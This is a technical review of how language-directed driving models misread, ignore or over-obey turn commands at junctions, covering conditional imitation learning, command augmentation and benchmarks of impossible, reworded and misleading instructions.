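# How language-directed driving models misread commands on unfamiliar roads and at ambiguous junctions

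## How a driving model receives a command

A language-directed driving model is a learned program that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "turn left at the lights", and returns a path for the car to follow or values for steering and speed. Any learned model that maps sensor input to driving is called a driving policy. A policy built on a vision-language model, which is a network first trained on large collections of images and text, is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The instruction is called the command, a term that also covers cruder inputs, such as a code for left, straight or right. A car can drive safely and still go the wrong way, so safe driving does not show that the command determines the route. This problem is as old as learned driving, but most of the experiments that address it directly date from 2025 and 2026.

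### Imitation learning at a junction

Most driving policies learn by imitation. Developers record human drivers and cut the recordings into pairs, each containing an observation o (the images and usually the car's speed) and the action a that the driver took next. They then adjust a function f to minimise the sum of ℓ(f(o), a) over all pairs, where ℓ penalises the difference between f(o) and a. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that this method assumes the observation explains the action. That is nearly true on a road without exits, but not at a junction, because the images don't show where the driver is going. One driver may turn left and another go straight on after seeing similar images.

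A policy's behavior at an ambiguous junction depends on its training loss. Suppose half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. A policy trained with squared error does best by predicting zero, which no driver chose. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an open driving model, describes how the averaged path at a fork runs between the lanes. Policies that generate a path by diffusion or flow matching, refining random noise step by step, can learn several paths and settle on one. This avoids the averaging, but the choice of exit is still a guess.

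Codevilla and colleagues added the missing variable, the command, to the policy's input. Each training example was a triple (o, c, a) of observation, command and action, and the policy became a = f(o, c). They used four commands: continue along the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. During recording, the driver pressed a button as soon as the intention was clear, so c was the driver's real intention and not a later reconstruction. The network received each command as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single one in it.

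Codevilla and colleagues compared two designs. In the command-input network, a small module processes the encoded command, and the network joins the result to the image and speed features before computing steering and acceleration. They noted that nothing forces this network to use the command. In the branched network, the command selects which of several output branches receives the image and speed features. Each command has its own branch, so the branch for left turns learns only from left turns.

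The simulated test ran in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. The policies learned from two hours of human driving in one town. For about 12 minutes of that time, the driver had to correct artificial disturbances to the steering. The policies then drove 50 routes of at least a kilometre in that town and 50 in a second town not used in training. For the physical test, the group drove a one-fifth-scale truck around a residential area by remote control for two hours, then let the policies steer it along a course with 14 intersections.

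| Policy | Routes completed, training town | Routes completed, new town | Turns the truck missed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | – | – |
| Arrow towards the destination | 24% | 30% | – | – |
| Command as extra input | 78% | 52% | 11.1% | 2.33 |
| One branch per command | 88% | 64% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Branched, no steering disturbances in training | 56% | 22% | 24.4% | 8.67 |
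| Branched, no artificial image variation in training | 80% | 0% | 73% | 39 |

(For the policy without a command, the paper reports 24% in its text and 26% in its table.) The command clearly helps here. The advantage of branching is less certain, because it is only five of 50 routes in the training town and six of 50 in the new one, though the truck results also favored branching. The last row shows a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Without varied images in training, the branched policy completed 80% of routes in the training town and none in the new town, although its commands were the same.

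In the first experiment to measure both obedience to commands and clean driving, the branched policy, which received commands, committed infractions more often than the policy without a command. In the training town, it drove only 2.34 km between infractions, compared with 5.76 km for the other policy. Codevilla and colleagues explain that a policy with no destination to reach takes the easier option at every junction.

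### Codes, route points and sentences

Branching needs a fixed list of commands, so a free-form sentence must be converted to one of them before it can select a branch. For this reason, policies that take language nearly always receive the command as an additional input instead.

Codes are still common, partly because of the data researchers use for training and testing. nuScenes is a collection of real drives that researchers use to compare a predicted path with the one the human driver took. NAVSIM takes difficult moments from other recordings, has the policy predict a single four-second path and scores it in a short simulation. In the NAVSIM planner that *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) examines, the command is a four-way code in the same vector as the car's velocity and acceleration.

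Drivers in such recordings did not enter a command, so dataset builders infer the command code from the path the car then took. This inference produces systematic errors. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a car that went straight on through a roundabout but was labelled "Turn Left" because it moved sideways. It also describes a driver who changes lanes well ahead of a distant turn while the code is still "Go Forward". A policy trained on such labels learns that the code does not reliably predict the path.

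A route point is a position on the intended route, in coordinates relative to the car. KE:SAI's policy can take points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead. *DriveZero* (2026) uses two, taken from the recorded future path during training and from the planned route in deployment. Points specify which exit to take far more exactly than a code does, but KE:SAI reports that policies steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road. Its remedy is to train first without points and then to drop each one with 91% probability, which leaves three quarters of the training samples with none.

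Sentences can carry distance and timing. The driving model in *2nd Place Solution for CVPR2024 E2E Challenge* (2025) takes commands such as "go straight for 50 meters" and "turn left now". But a sentence doesn't always carry more information than a code. To test a VLA beside planners that take codes, *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) turned the three codes into "Turn left", "Go straight" and "Turn right". Longer sentences also require command grounding, which a route point avoids. Command grounding means linking the words to the right road, lane, object and moment, and acting on that link.

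Hua and colleagues compared the forms of command on NAVSIM, which scores models from 0 to 100. Their model scored 85.9 with no navigation input, 86.1 with a code, 86.4 with turn-by-turn text and 88.2 with that text plus four route points ten metres apart. The route points come from road centrelines, so they also show the model where the road goes. The group added heavy noise to the points to limit this, but some of the gain may still come from road geometry rather than from a better command.

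### From camera and text to path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights anyone can download, show the parts of a current VLA. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, traced the released code of the first version from input to output:

1. Four cameras each supply their four latest frames. Alongside these sixteen images come a text prompt and the ego history, which is the car's own recent motion, here 16 positions over 1.6 seconds.
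2. Tokenizers divide all this into small units called tokens: image patches of 14 by 14 pixels, pieces of words, and coded positions that share a vocabulary with the words.
3. A vision encoder converts the patches into vectors that a language model can process together with text.
4. A language decoder with 36 layers processes the whole sequence and generates a short written reasoning about the situation. It keeps its intermediate results for every token in a store, the key-value cache.
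5. An action decoder starts from a random series of accelerations and curvatures and refines it ten times, drawing on that store each time. The final series has 64 steps of a tenth of a second, which a simple vehicle model converts into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The standard prompt for Alpamayo 1 asks for reasoning and a trajectory but does not specify a turn. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the next version adds navigation guidance and includes user commands among its text inputs. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has a language backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action decoder of 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). In NVIDIA's published simulator settings for that model, route points are off and it receives navigation only as language.

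The words of a command can therefore affect the path in two ways. They can change the written reasoning, which in turn conditions the path, or they can act directly, since the action decoder attends to the stored results of every layer, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. The architecture allows both routes but does not require the model to use either. The model receives a few words of command alongside sixteen images and a motion history. Even in a VLA with billions of parameters, training alone determines how much those words affect the path, as it did in the command-input network of 2017.

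### Why a trained policy can ignore the command

Let o now stand for everything except the command, so both the images and the ego history. Write H(c | o) for the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the command once o is given. The information that the command adds about the action is then

I(a; c | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | o, a) ≤ H(c | o).

If the scene and the car's motion already reveal the command, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the policy can learn almost nothing from the words. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for robot arms. *APT* (2026) applies it to training. When H(c | o) is at most ε, the best policy without language has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with it. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the recorded action.

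An invented example of 1,000 moments from recorded drives shows how small ε can be. In 900 of them, the road has no exit. In another 90, the car is nearing a junction but has already braked and moved into a turning lane, which reveals the manoeuvre. In the remaining 10, the car could equally well turn left or go straight, and the recordings contain five of each. The command is uncertain only in these ten moments, by one bit each, so H(c | o) is 10/1,000, or 0.01 bit per moment, which is the most that any policy can gain by using the command.

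The incentive is just as small in metres. Displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. Suppose a wrong choice of exit adds an error of 8 m and every other prediction is perfect. A policy that always goes straight at the ten open junctions is wrong five times, so its ADE over the whole set is 5 × 8/1,000 = 0.04 m. If it is tested with both "go straight" and "turn left" at each of the ten, it still always goes straight, so it carries out half of the commands but cannot carry out both at any junction.

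The 90 moments in the turning lane cause a different problem. The command and the scene agree in every one of them, so the data contain no evidence about which the model should follow when they conflict. Codevilla and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of examples of each command, which makes turns more frequent but adds no examples of conflict.

The bound shows that a model can ignore the command with little increase in loss. It does not show that training must produce such a model, since even a reduction of 0.01 bit is a gain and a large network may find it. *APT* argues that training drifts towards the policy without language because that policy is simpler, a tendency that is plausible but unproven. The bound applies to a logarithmic loss, whereas many path decoders, including Alpamayo's, train on squared error. The same reasoning applies to them by analogy, with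 variance in place of entropy.

Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training a robot-arm model with the instructions removed. On a large set of varied recordings, its loss settled at 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model, which was trained with instructions. They call the two losses comparable, although the first is more than 50% higher. The success rates are better evidence. In three of the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, each scene has only one task, and the model without instructions succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials. In the fourth part, the same objects serve several tasks, and its success rate fell to 9.8%, while the full model reached 97.4%. Ordinary training therefore did teach the full model to use the instructions where the training data left the choice of task open.

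A car's own motion is another clue to what it will do next. On nuScenes, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own state dominated the results. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planned paths hardly changed when the images were severely corrupted but changed a lot when the speed was altered. These findings compare motion with vision, not with commands, but they matter here because a strong motion cue makes the command easier to predict and so less useful.

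Hua and colleagues varied the command given to the planner TransFuser, which scored 84.0 on NAVSIM with the correct code, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with a random one. NAVSIM's score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. It has no separate term for taking the correct exit, so developers get little warning when a policy disregards the code. The score can be high even when the policy cannot see the current scene. Löwens and colleagues replaced the camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same place and still obtained 91.1, against 93.7 with the cameras. Policies do much worse when tested directly on whether they follow instructions. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that 93.2% of successful simulated runs had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction.

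### Five different errors

"The car did not do what the passenger asked" can describe five separate faults. Take the command "turn left at the lights":

| Error | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the command | It goes straight on, exactly as it would have done after "go straight" |
| Choosing the wrong exit or object | It turns left into a car park just before the lights |
| Acting at the wrong time | It picks the correct street but starts to steer ten metres too soon |
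| Obeying an impossible command | The street on the left is one-way towards the junction, and the car enters it |
| Choosing correctly but failing to complete the manoeuvre | It begins the correct turn, runs wide and stops against the kerb |

These errors have different causes and need different fixes. When a model takes the wrong exit or mistimes a turn, it has responded to the command but failed to ground it correctly. When a model obeys an impossible command, it gives the words more weight than what the cameras show, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring a command. For example, Hua and colleagues report that TransFuser, given the command "Turn Right" at a roundabout, planned a path against the traffic. Making a policy more responsive to commands may well reduce the number it ignores but lead to more errors of this kind.

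It is seldom possible to tell from one run why a car failed to follow a command. A car that goes straight on after "turn left" may have ignored the words, failed to detect the side street or planned a turn that its controller could not execute. You et al. therefore start the same scene twice, with opposite instructions that are both feasible. They also judge each run by a strict criterion and a looser one, which helps identify cars that responded correctly but did not finish.

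### Tests with and without driving

An open-loop test scores the path that a policy predicts from recorded data, without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and meets the consequences of its own actions. NVIDIA explains the difference with a lane change. In a replayed recording, the vehicle in the next lane may keep to its old trajectory whatever the car does, whereas a reactive simulator can make it respond. By this definition NAVSIM is open-loop, despite its short simulation, because the policy plans once and never gets a new image in response to its own driving. (A second version of NAVSIM adds synthetic views from shifted positions.)

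The recording used in an open-loop test contains only the path the driver took, so it provides no correct path for a counterfactual command, meaning a feasible command other than the one the driver carried out. A common variant of the displacement error hides this problem further because it scores only the best of several sampled paths. NVIDIA reports 0.911 m for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.916 m for its predecessor, both for the best of six. At a fork, a policy that sends some samples left and others straight on will usually have a good one among the six, whatever the command was.

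Closed-loop tests avoid this because the tester can check which exit the car took. However, the result also depends on everything else that happens on the way there. If the car collides with something before the junction, the test records a failure to turn left, even if the policy had planned the turn correctly.

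## Turn commands the road does not allow

A policy that always obeys its command will leave the road if someone says "turn left" where there is no street on the left. Passengers make such mistakes, and so does navigation software when roadworks close a street. A command can also arrive after the car has passed the turning, or not arrive at all. The recordings of Codevilla and colleagues contain hardly any of these cases, because the driver who entered each command also carried it out. Researchers began to study these cases in 2019, with networks far smaller than a current VLA. Several of these networks stayed on the road when they received an impossible command. They may have detected that the turn was impossible, or they may simply have tended to follow the road. A large test that helps to distinguish these explanations appeared only in 2026.

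### Training a policy to overrule its command

In *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019) reused those recordings and the same four commands, calling them "stay in lane", "straight", "left turn" and "right turn". With correct commands, the command-input network completed 56% of routes in the training town and the branched network 73%, or 84% with hand-written driving rules from its released code. Their own model, NDID, reached 88% without branches. When they sent turn commands on straight stretches with no side street, all of these models veered off the road. At a T-junction, where the road ahead ends and the car must turn, every model drove into the barrier when "stay in lane" was the only command.

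Command augmentation, the proposed remedy, creates new training examples without new driving. Each example now has both an issued command, which the car receives, and an executed command, which describes what the driver did.

| Recorded situation | Issued command | Executed command | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road without an exit | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | Recording |
| Road without an exit | Straight | Stay in lane | Added copy |
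| Road without an exit | Right turn | Stay in lane | Added copy |
| Road without an exit | Left turn | Stay in lane | Added copy |
| Left turn at a junction | Left turn | Left turn | Recording |
| Left turn at a junction | Stay in lane | Left turn | Added copy |

The copies keep the original image, speed and driver's action, so on a road without an exit the same image and action appear with all four issued commands. For these examples, the command gives no information about the action (I(a; c | o) = 0), and the best fit is a policy that stays in lane whatever command it receives. Wang and colleagues deliberately teach the policy to ignore the command, but only where the road has no exit. The same copies cover a turn command that comes much too early, while the car is still on a stretch without an exit.

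The last row covers a missing command. The driver turned left, but the command in the copy is "stay in lane", so the policy learns to take an exit that a driver took in a similar place. Where drivers turned both ways at the same T-junction, the policy's choice is arbitrary, but either exit is better than driving into the barrier.

The extended model, CANDID, first predicts the executed command from the issued command, the image, the speed and a random variable that represents other variation in the driver's behavior. It then predicts steering and pedals from the executed command. In use, the only command it receives is the issued one. An operator can still force the car onto the pavement by setting the executed command directly, so only the first step provides protection.

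Wang and colleagues tested this by changing 10% of all commands at random. CANDID completed 83% of routes in the training town and 65% in a second town. The other models completed 7% to 19%, mostly on very short routes. At the T-junction without a turn command, CANDID turned right. Wang and colleagues don't report a score for CANDID with every command correct, so it is unclear whether the added examples make the model less likely to follow correct turn commands.

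The examples also never pair "left turn" with a junction that has roads ahead and to the right but none to the left. At every junction in the data, a turn command matches an existing exit. A policy could therefore learn the cruder rule of obeying turn commands at junctions and ignoring them elsewhere.

Commands given as sentences raise the same problem. In *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions*, Roh, Paxton and colleagues (2019) collected such commands by having one player direct another through a driving game by voice. In 913 of the 4,889 phrases they counted, the speaker asked for something the car in their setup could not do. They removed these phrases before building templates for training.

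Their model has two levels. A high-level policy takes a sentence such as "take the second left" and chooses a sub-task: turn left, turn right, go straight through a junction, follow the lane or finish. A low-level policy for that sub-task then steers and sets the throttle. At each step it also predicts whether the sub-task is over, and once two of the last three predictions are positive, the high-level policy chooses the next sub-task.

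This structure also prevents a badly timed command from pulling the car out of a turn halfway through. In one demonstration, a user interrupted the car three times at random moments, often while it was turning. Each time, the car completed the manoeuvre it had begun and dropped the rest of its plan. A single demonstration drive is not enough to estimate how often this fails.

For impossible instructions, the group trained a fixed response. The car should stop if the sentence says "go straight" and no road leads straight on, and it should go straight if the sentence asks for a turn that does not exist. They then tested the model on misleading instructions alone. These are the success rates in a town that the model had not seen in training:

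| What the high-level policy receives | One instruction | Two instructions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 100% | 65.2% |
| Sentence and road image | 100% | 95.7% |
| Sentence, road image and earlier sub-tasks | 100% | 92.8% |

Surprisingly, the high-level policy without an image never failed on single instructions (first column), even though it cannot tell that a turn is missing. The safe behavior probably came from the low-level policies, which do receive the image. Roh and colleagues had trained each of these on some road before and after the junction as well, so even the left-turn policy had learned to follow a lane. A car can therefore score perfectly on single impossible turns by just following the road, without detecting that anything is wrong.

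Images matter once there are two instructions, perhaps because the policy must know whether the first turn existed before it can work out which junction the second refers to. These images were unusually easy to interpret because the simulator supplied an exact mask of which pixels were road. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a car would perform if it had to find the road itself. With ordinary, feasible instructions, replacing the mask with colour images reduced the full model's success in the new town from 97.0% to 61.3%.

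### Junctions with one exit missing

In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) test the case that command augmentation leaves out. They chose ten crossings of each of three types in a CARLA town: those without a right exit, those without a left exit and those without a road straight ahead. Each policy made 60 runs, approaching every crossing once with a command for the missing direction and once with "follow lane", the command a car would still have if its navigation failed.

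A human driver told to make a turn the road does not allow might stop before the junction or pick one of the available roads, so the group accepted both. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the crossing.

Two of the five policies, Learning by Cheating and MaRLn, were among the best of their time. Learning by Cheating imitates a teacher policy that had access to the simulator's map. MaRLn learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on top of a fixed perception network. The group trained the other three policies itself, also by reinforcement learning. One received the simulator's exact labels for each pixel, one received camera images, and one received camera images but also had to predict the pixel labels. Each cell below gives the number of unsafe runs out of ten, first under the impossible command and then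 under "follow lane".

| Policy | No right exit | No left exit | No road ahead | Unsafe runs of 60 | Routes completed with correct commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 8 | 23 | 100% |
| MaRLn | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 13 | 100% |
| Pixel labels as input | 0 / 0 | 10 / 6 | 9 / 10 | 35 | 100% |
| Camera images | 0 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 16 | 82% |
| Camera images, labels as second task | 0 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 | 90% |

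The last column, for the training town and weather, shows that a normal benchmark reveals little about this fault. The policy with the most unsafe runs had a perfect score there, and the one with the fewest completed only 90% of routes.

A missing right exit caused almost no trouble. Carton and colleagues suggest that the cars stayed on course because pavement was always visible on the right. When the left exit was missing, MaRLn kept its course. Learning by Cheating swerved slightly and then, in half of the runs, stopped abruptly in the crossing. The policy with pixel labels turned left at once and usually crashed.

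The T-junction was the hardest case. Learning by Cheating mostly drove straight ahead into whatever was there, even a wall. MaRLn turned correctly under "follow lane". When commanded to go straight, it continued ahead but seldom hit anything, because it stopped in the middle of the junction. The policy with the second task turned left or right in every run, even when the command was to go straight.

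That last result is the best evidence in the older studies that a policy can give the road priority over the command. A T-junction has no lane ahead, so continuing straight leads to a crash. The policy had to find an exit that the command did not mention. But the sample is small, with only 20 runs at ten junctions, in clear weather and in the town where the policy had trained.

Carton and colleagues offer an untested explanation for why one policy turned left where there was no road. It had always received perfect lane markings, so it had learned to begin a turn on command and then line up with the markings of the new road. Without a road there were no markings, and the car could not correct itself. The policies that used camera images had trained with blur, rain and erased patches, so they had to use other cues such as the pavement. Carton and colleagues also conclude that learning by trial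 and error does not by itself protect a policy from wrong commands. Their results support this, since four of the five policies learned that way and their unsafe runs ranged from 3 to 35.

### Misleading sentences in LangAuto

By the end of 2023, driving models had begun to use large language models. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presented a driving model that takes free-form instructions, and LangAuto, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA for testing it. LMDrive's vision encoder takes input from four cameras and a laser scanner and summarises each moment in 406 tokens. Most of these represent a map of the surroundings seen from above, five concern the future path and one concerns the traffic light. The Q-Former then compresses the 406 tokens to four, so that a language model of seven billion parameters can process up to 40 moments along with the instruction. The language model's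 weights stay frozen. From its output, LMDrive predicts waypoints for a conventional controller to follow and whether the car has completed the instruction.

Both the training data and the benchmark contain misleading instructions. A program checks what kind of road the car is on and draws an instruction that does not fit it:

| Where the car is | Misleading instructions |
|---|---|
| Single-lane road | Change lane, turn left or right, take a roundabout exit |
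| Road that is not a highway | Continue on, join or leave the highway |
| Road without a roundabout | Take the first, second or third exit |
| Road without an intersection | Turn left or right, join or leave a highway, take a roundabout exit |
| T-junction where a left turn is prohibited | Turn left, change lane |
| T-junction where a right turn is prohibited | Turn right, change lane |
| In the middle of a turn | Change lane |

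In the benchmark, about 5% of instructions are misleading, and each lasts one to two seconds. The car should reject them and drive safely until the next correct instruction arrives. In training, Shao and colleagues label a misleading instruction as "completed" after about one second. LMDrive therefore has no separate output for an impossible instruction and learns to treat it as already carried out. This lets the car continue to the next instruction, but it would not tell a passenger that the last one was impossible.

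LangAuto measures whether a model rejects misleading instructions only indirectly, through its driving score. This score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction score that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. A run ends if the car strays too far from its route. A misleading instruction therefore lowers the score only if it leads to an infraction, a detour or a delay that keeps the car from finishing. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8 to 17 metres in one to two seconds, so a model that is slow to react to any instruction will often avoid a penalty.

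Misleading instructions are also rare. The shortest routes, under 150 metres, have 5.1 navigation instructions on average. If 5% of instructions are misleading, that is about one for every four routes. Routes over 500 metres average 20.3 instructions, so they would have about one misleading instruction each.

The best version of LMDrive scored 66.5 on the shortest routes, 50.6 on those of 150 to 500 metres and 36.2 on the longest. These scores include the misleading instructions, and Shao and colleagues report none without them, so readers cannot tell how much the instructions lowered the scores. The nearest comparison is in *ICR-Drive* (2026), where misleading instructions lowered LMDrive's score by 33.64 points on the shortest routes but only 4.40 on the longest. Shao and colleagues' only direct evidence that the model rejects such instructions is one illustrated scene, in which it was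 told to "Hang a right up front" in a left-turn-only lane and responded by planning a slower, safe path.

Even LMDrive's basic scores vary. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) lists them as 52.19, 41.50 and 27.46 on the same three route lengths. *LAD-Drive* (2026) reports that the released model's steering is poorly calibrated, so some of its missed turns may be unrelated to the instruction.

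### Refusal or lane keeping

A policy that never leaves its lane would pass most of these tests, because it would ignore every misleading instruction and every command to turn where there is no side street. It would also be unable to follow any route that requires a turn, but a test that contains only impossible turns would not show this.

One planner close to this description is WA-JEPA, which scores 91.7 on NAVSIM. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed its command from left to right at T-junctions and left everything else the same. The end of its planned path moved by less than one degree, whereas UniAD and AutoVLA turned their plans by about 80 degrees. In closed-loop simulation, WA-JEPA reached the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one way to continue and at 65% of those with a choice. It follows the road and hardly responds to the command, so a command the road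 does not allow would have little effect on it.

A test needs at least four cases to distinguish recognition from habit. It should give the commands "turn left" and "go straight" at a junction with a left exit and at a similar place without one. A policy that uses both the command and the road layout turns left in only one case. A policy that only follows its lane turns in none, and one that obeys the command without checking the road turns, or tries to, in two. The paired instructions of You and colleagues cover the two cases at the junction with a left exit, where both commands are feasible.

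Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came close to the full design in *PlanContext*. They took scenes from NAVSIM and changed the command code but kept the images and the car's past motion the same. They then compared the four-second paths that each of 23 models planned under the original and new commands. They used map data to determine whether and when the new command was feasible. To succeed, a model had to respond correctly to the change, keep the whole car within the permitted road area and pass checks for collisions, traffic lights and comfort. The table gives results over all 23 models, first for choice of direction alone under the new command and then for full success.

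| Situation under the new command | Correct response | Correct direction | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit reachable within 2 seconds | Take it | 44.9% | 10.0% |
| Exit 4.5 to 8 seconds away | Wait | 94.4% | 62.9% |
| No such road nearby | Continue | 92.5% | 73.3% |
| Car already committed to another exit | Continue | 88.1% | 35.0% |

The models did far better when the correct response was to carry on as before. An otherwise flawless driver that ignored every new command would succeed in 6,116 of the 6,450 cases in the table's four groups, or 95%. Li and colleagues therefore combine the score for possible exits, S₁, with the average for the other three groups, S₂, as √(S₁ × S₂), which is zero for a model that never takes an exit. One such model, DynVLA, scored 0% on possible exits, where the car should change direction. It averaged 64.5% on impossible, early and late commands, where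 the car should hold its course, a higher average than most of the other models had.

StateMLP, a simple network that uses the car's state but no images, has the opposite fault, because it responds to the command but cannot detect whether there is a road. It successfully took 15.6% of the possible exits, more than many models with cameras, but averaged 8.7% in the other three groups. OneVL, the best model overall, successfully took 22.5% of the possible exits and averaged 68.8% in the other groups, for a combined score of 39.3.

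The 10% score for possible exits understates how often the models responded to commands. In 45% of cases the planned path ended nearer to the requested exit than to the original one, so the models often chose the correct direction but then cut a corner or ran wide. When the command came after the car had passed the exit, they rarely tried to go back, but in more than half of these cases part of the car left the permitted area. The direction scores are therefore a better guide to whether a policy takes both the command and the road into account. These scores were 45% for possible turns and 92.5% for impossible ones, which shows some response to possible turns, strong resistance to impossible ones and a clear bias towards holding course.

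The test leaves room for doubt, partly because the "left" code covers more than turns. NAVSIM assigns it whenever the route shifts at least two metres to the left over the next 20 metres, which also includes lane changes and sharp bends. A model that drifts left on a road without a left turn may be following one of the meanings the code had in training.

The other is that scenes with and without an exit also differ in other ways, such as speed, since cars slow down before junctions. Gao and colleagues found that the command determines the plan of DrivoR, another NAVSIM planner, only at low speed. DrivoR has the third-highest combined score in the test by Li and colleagues, with 19.8% for possible exits and 61.2% for the rest. Some of that score may come from simply obeying turn commands when the car is slow, which would often give the right answer without any check for a side street. Comparing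 scenes matched for speed would show how much of the score comes from this rule.

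## Reworded, vague and contradictory instructions

In the tests described so far, the command was clear but the road did not allow it. In other cases, the road has the exit the passenger wants, but the instruction is unusually worded, incomplete or in conflict with the planned route. In *ICR-Drive*, published in April 2026, Hamid, Cui and Liang gave such instructions to two driving models and found that even a harmless paraphrase could lower a model's score from 70 to 55. Some of the drops in score are hard to tell from chance. Others are unavoidable, because no driver can reliably take the correct turn if the instruction leaves out its direction. A car given such an instruction can guess, wait or ask.

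### The same route in different words

Hamid and colleagues used LangAuto, the CARLA benchmark that came with LMDrive. For each route they kept the map, weather, traffic density and random seed the same and changed only the text of the instructions. Templates produced the new texts in four families. These are the examples for the original instruction "Proceed ahead and make a left turn":

| Family | What changes | Example |
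|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Synonyms and word order | "Just up ahead, take a left." |
| Ambiguity | Direction, place or distance is missing | "Make a turn up ahead." |
| Noise | Typos, capitals, punctuation | "turm left at the junciton." |
| Misleading | The text contradicts the route | "Ignore the navigation and turn right." |

With eight variants per family, each route had 32 alternative sets of instructions. The effect of variant k of family f on route r is

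ΔM(r) = M(π, r, x_f,k) − M(π, r, x₀),

where π is the driving policy, x₀ the original instructions, x_f,k the rewritten ones and M a score. The group calculated this difference for the share of the route completed, for the infraction score and for LangAuto's driving score, which combines the two. A negative value means that the car did worse with the new words.

The two models were LMDrive and BEVDriver, which has a similar structure but first merges its camera images and laser scans into a single map of features seen from above. Hamid and colleagues used the released version of each model without further training. They also repeated the test with instructions rewritten by GPT-4o, which they prompted once per family. The first row of the table gives the driving score with the original instructions. The other rows give the change from that score, first for the templates and then for GPT-4o.

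| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full benchmark | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | −14.94 / −17.36 | +5.11 / +7.98 | −8.98 / −8.89 | −5.59 / −7.65 |
| Ambiguity | −15.18 / −33.77 | −7.10 / −6.12 | −9.76 / −9.62 | −17.65 / −14.57 |
| Noise | −14.37 / −15.19 | +9.44 / −5.04 | −0.53 / −1.96 | −6.12 / −2.72 |
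| Misleading | −33.64 / −27.41 | −4.40 / −7.87 | −32.50 / −12.78 | −14.25 / −20.05 |

Nearly all the changes are negative, mostly because the cars completed less of their routes. They did not generally drive less safely. With vague instructions on the full benchmark, BEVDriver's infraction score improved from 0.820 to 0.949, while its route completion fell from 59.7% to 32.0%. A car that leaves its route early has less time to break a rule, so a better infraction score doesn't mean it handled the instruction better.

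### Run-to-run noise

Three of the 32 score changes are positive, all for LMDrive on the full benchmark. Typos raised its score by 9.44 points and template paraphrases by 5.11. There is no obvious reason why typos would make an instruction easier to follow, and Hamid and colleagues take these gains as a sign that LMDrive is unstable under rewording. They suggest that on hard routes, where the model often fails anyway, a paraphrase occasionally produces better waypoints by chance.

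Chance is at least as good an explanation. A fixed seed gives every run the same starting conditions, but traffic reacts to the car, so a small early difference in its path can lead to a very different situation a minute later. In the published protocol, each route is run once with the original instructions and eight times with each family of template rewrites, and the results have no error bars. The original score is therefore the least certain number in each column, and every change in that column is measured from it. If bad luck made LMDrive's 35.63 five points too low, all the changes below it are five points too high.

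Comparing the families with each other removes this shared error but leaves a gap of more than 14 points unexplained. LMDrive scored 45.07 with the template typos and 30.59 with GPT-4o's typos, although both sets of instructions mean the same thing. Either the exact misspelling matters a great deal or scores vary this much from run to run. Several runs with the same instructions and different seeds would show which. Until someone does this, a change of five or ten points on the full benchmark is weak evidence of a real difference.

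With the original instructions, LMDrive scores published by different groups on the short routes range from 52.19 to the 70.40 measured here. This range is only a rough guide to the noise within one laboratory, and probably overstates it because the groups may have used different versions and settings, but it is wider than the loss from paraphrasing.

The results on the short routes are more convincing. Two independent sets of paraphrases lowered LMDrive's score by 14.94 and 17.36 points and BEVDriver's by 8.98 and 8.89, so each model lost nearly the same amount with both sets. Each model's two losses are measured from the same original score, which could have been high by chance, but that would have to be true of both models to explain the losses. These models probably do depend on the style of instruction they saw in training.

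One remedy is to interpret the wording once, before driving begins. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes an agent for simulated highway traffic that does this. A decision model called Jev classifies each request by how fast or gently the passenger wants to travel and which manoeuvre, if any, they want. The agent then adds a standard phrase, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic", to the passenger's own words. In a test on ten scenes, the agent achieved what the passenger wanted in 90% of trials with this step and in 65% without it. Most of the difference came from paraphrases and commands in Chinese.

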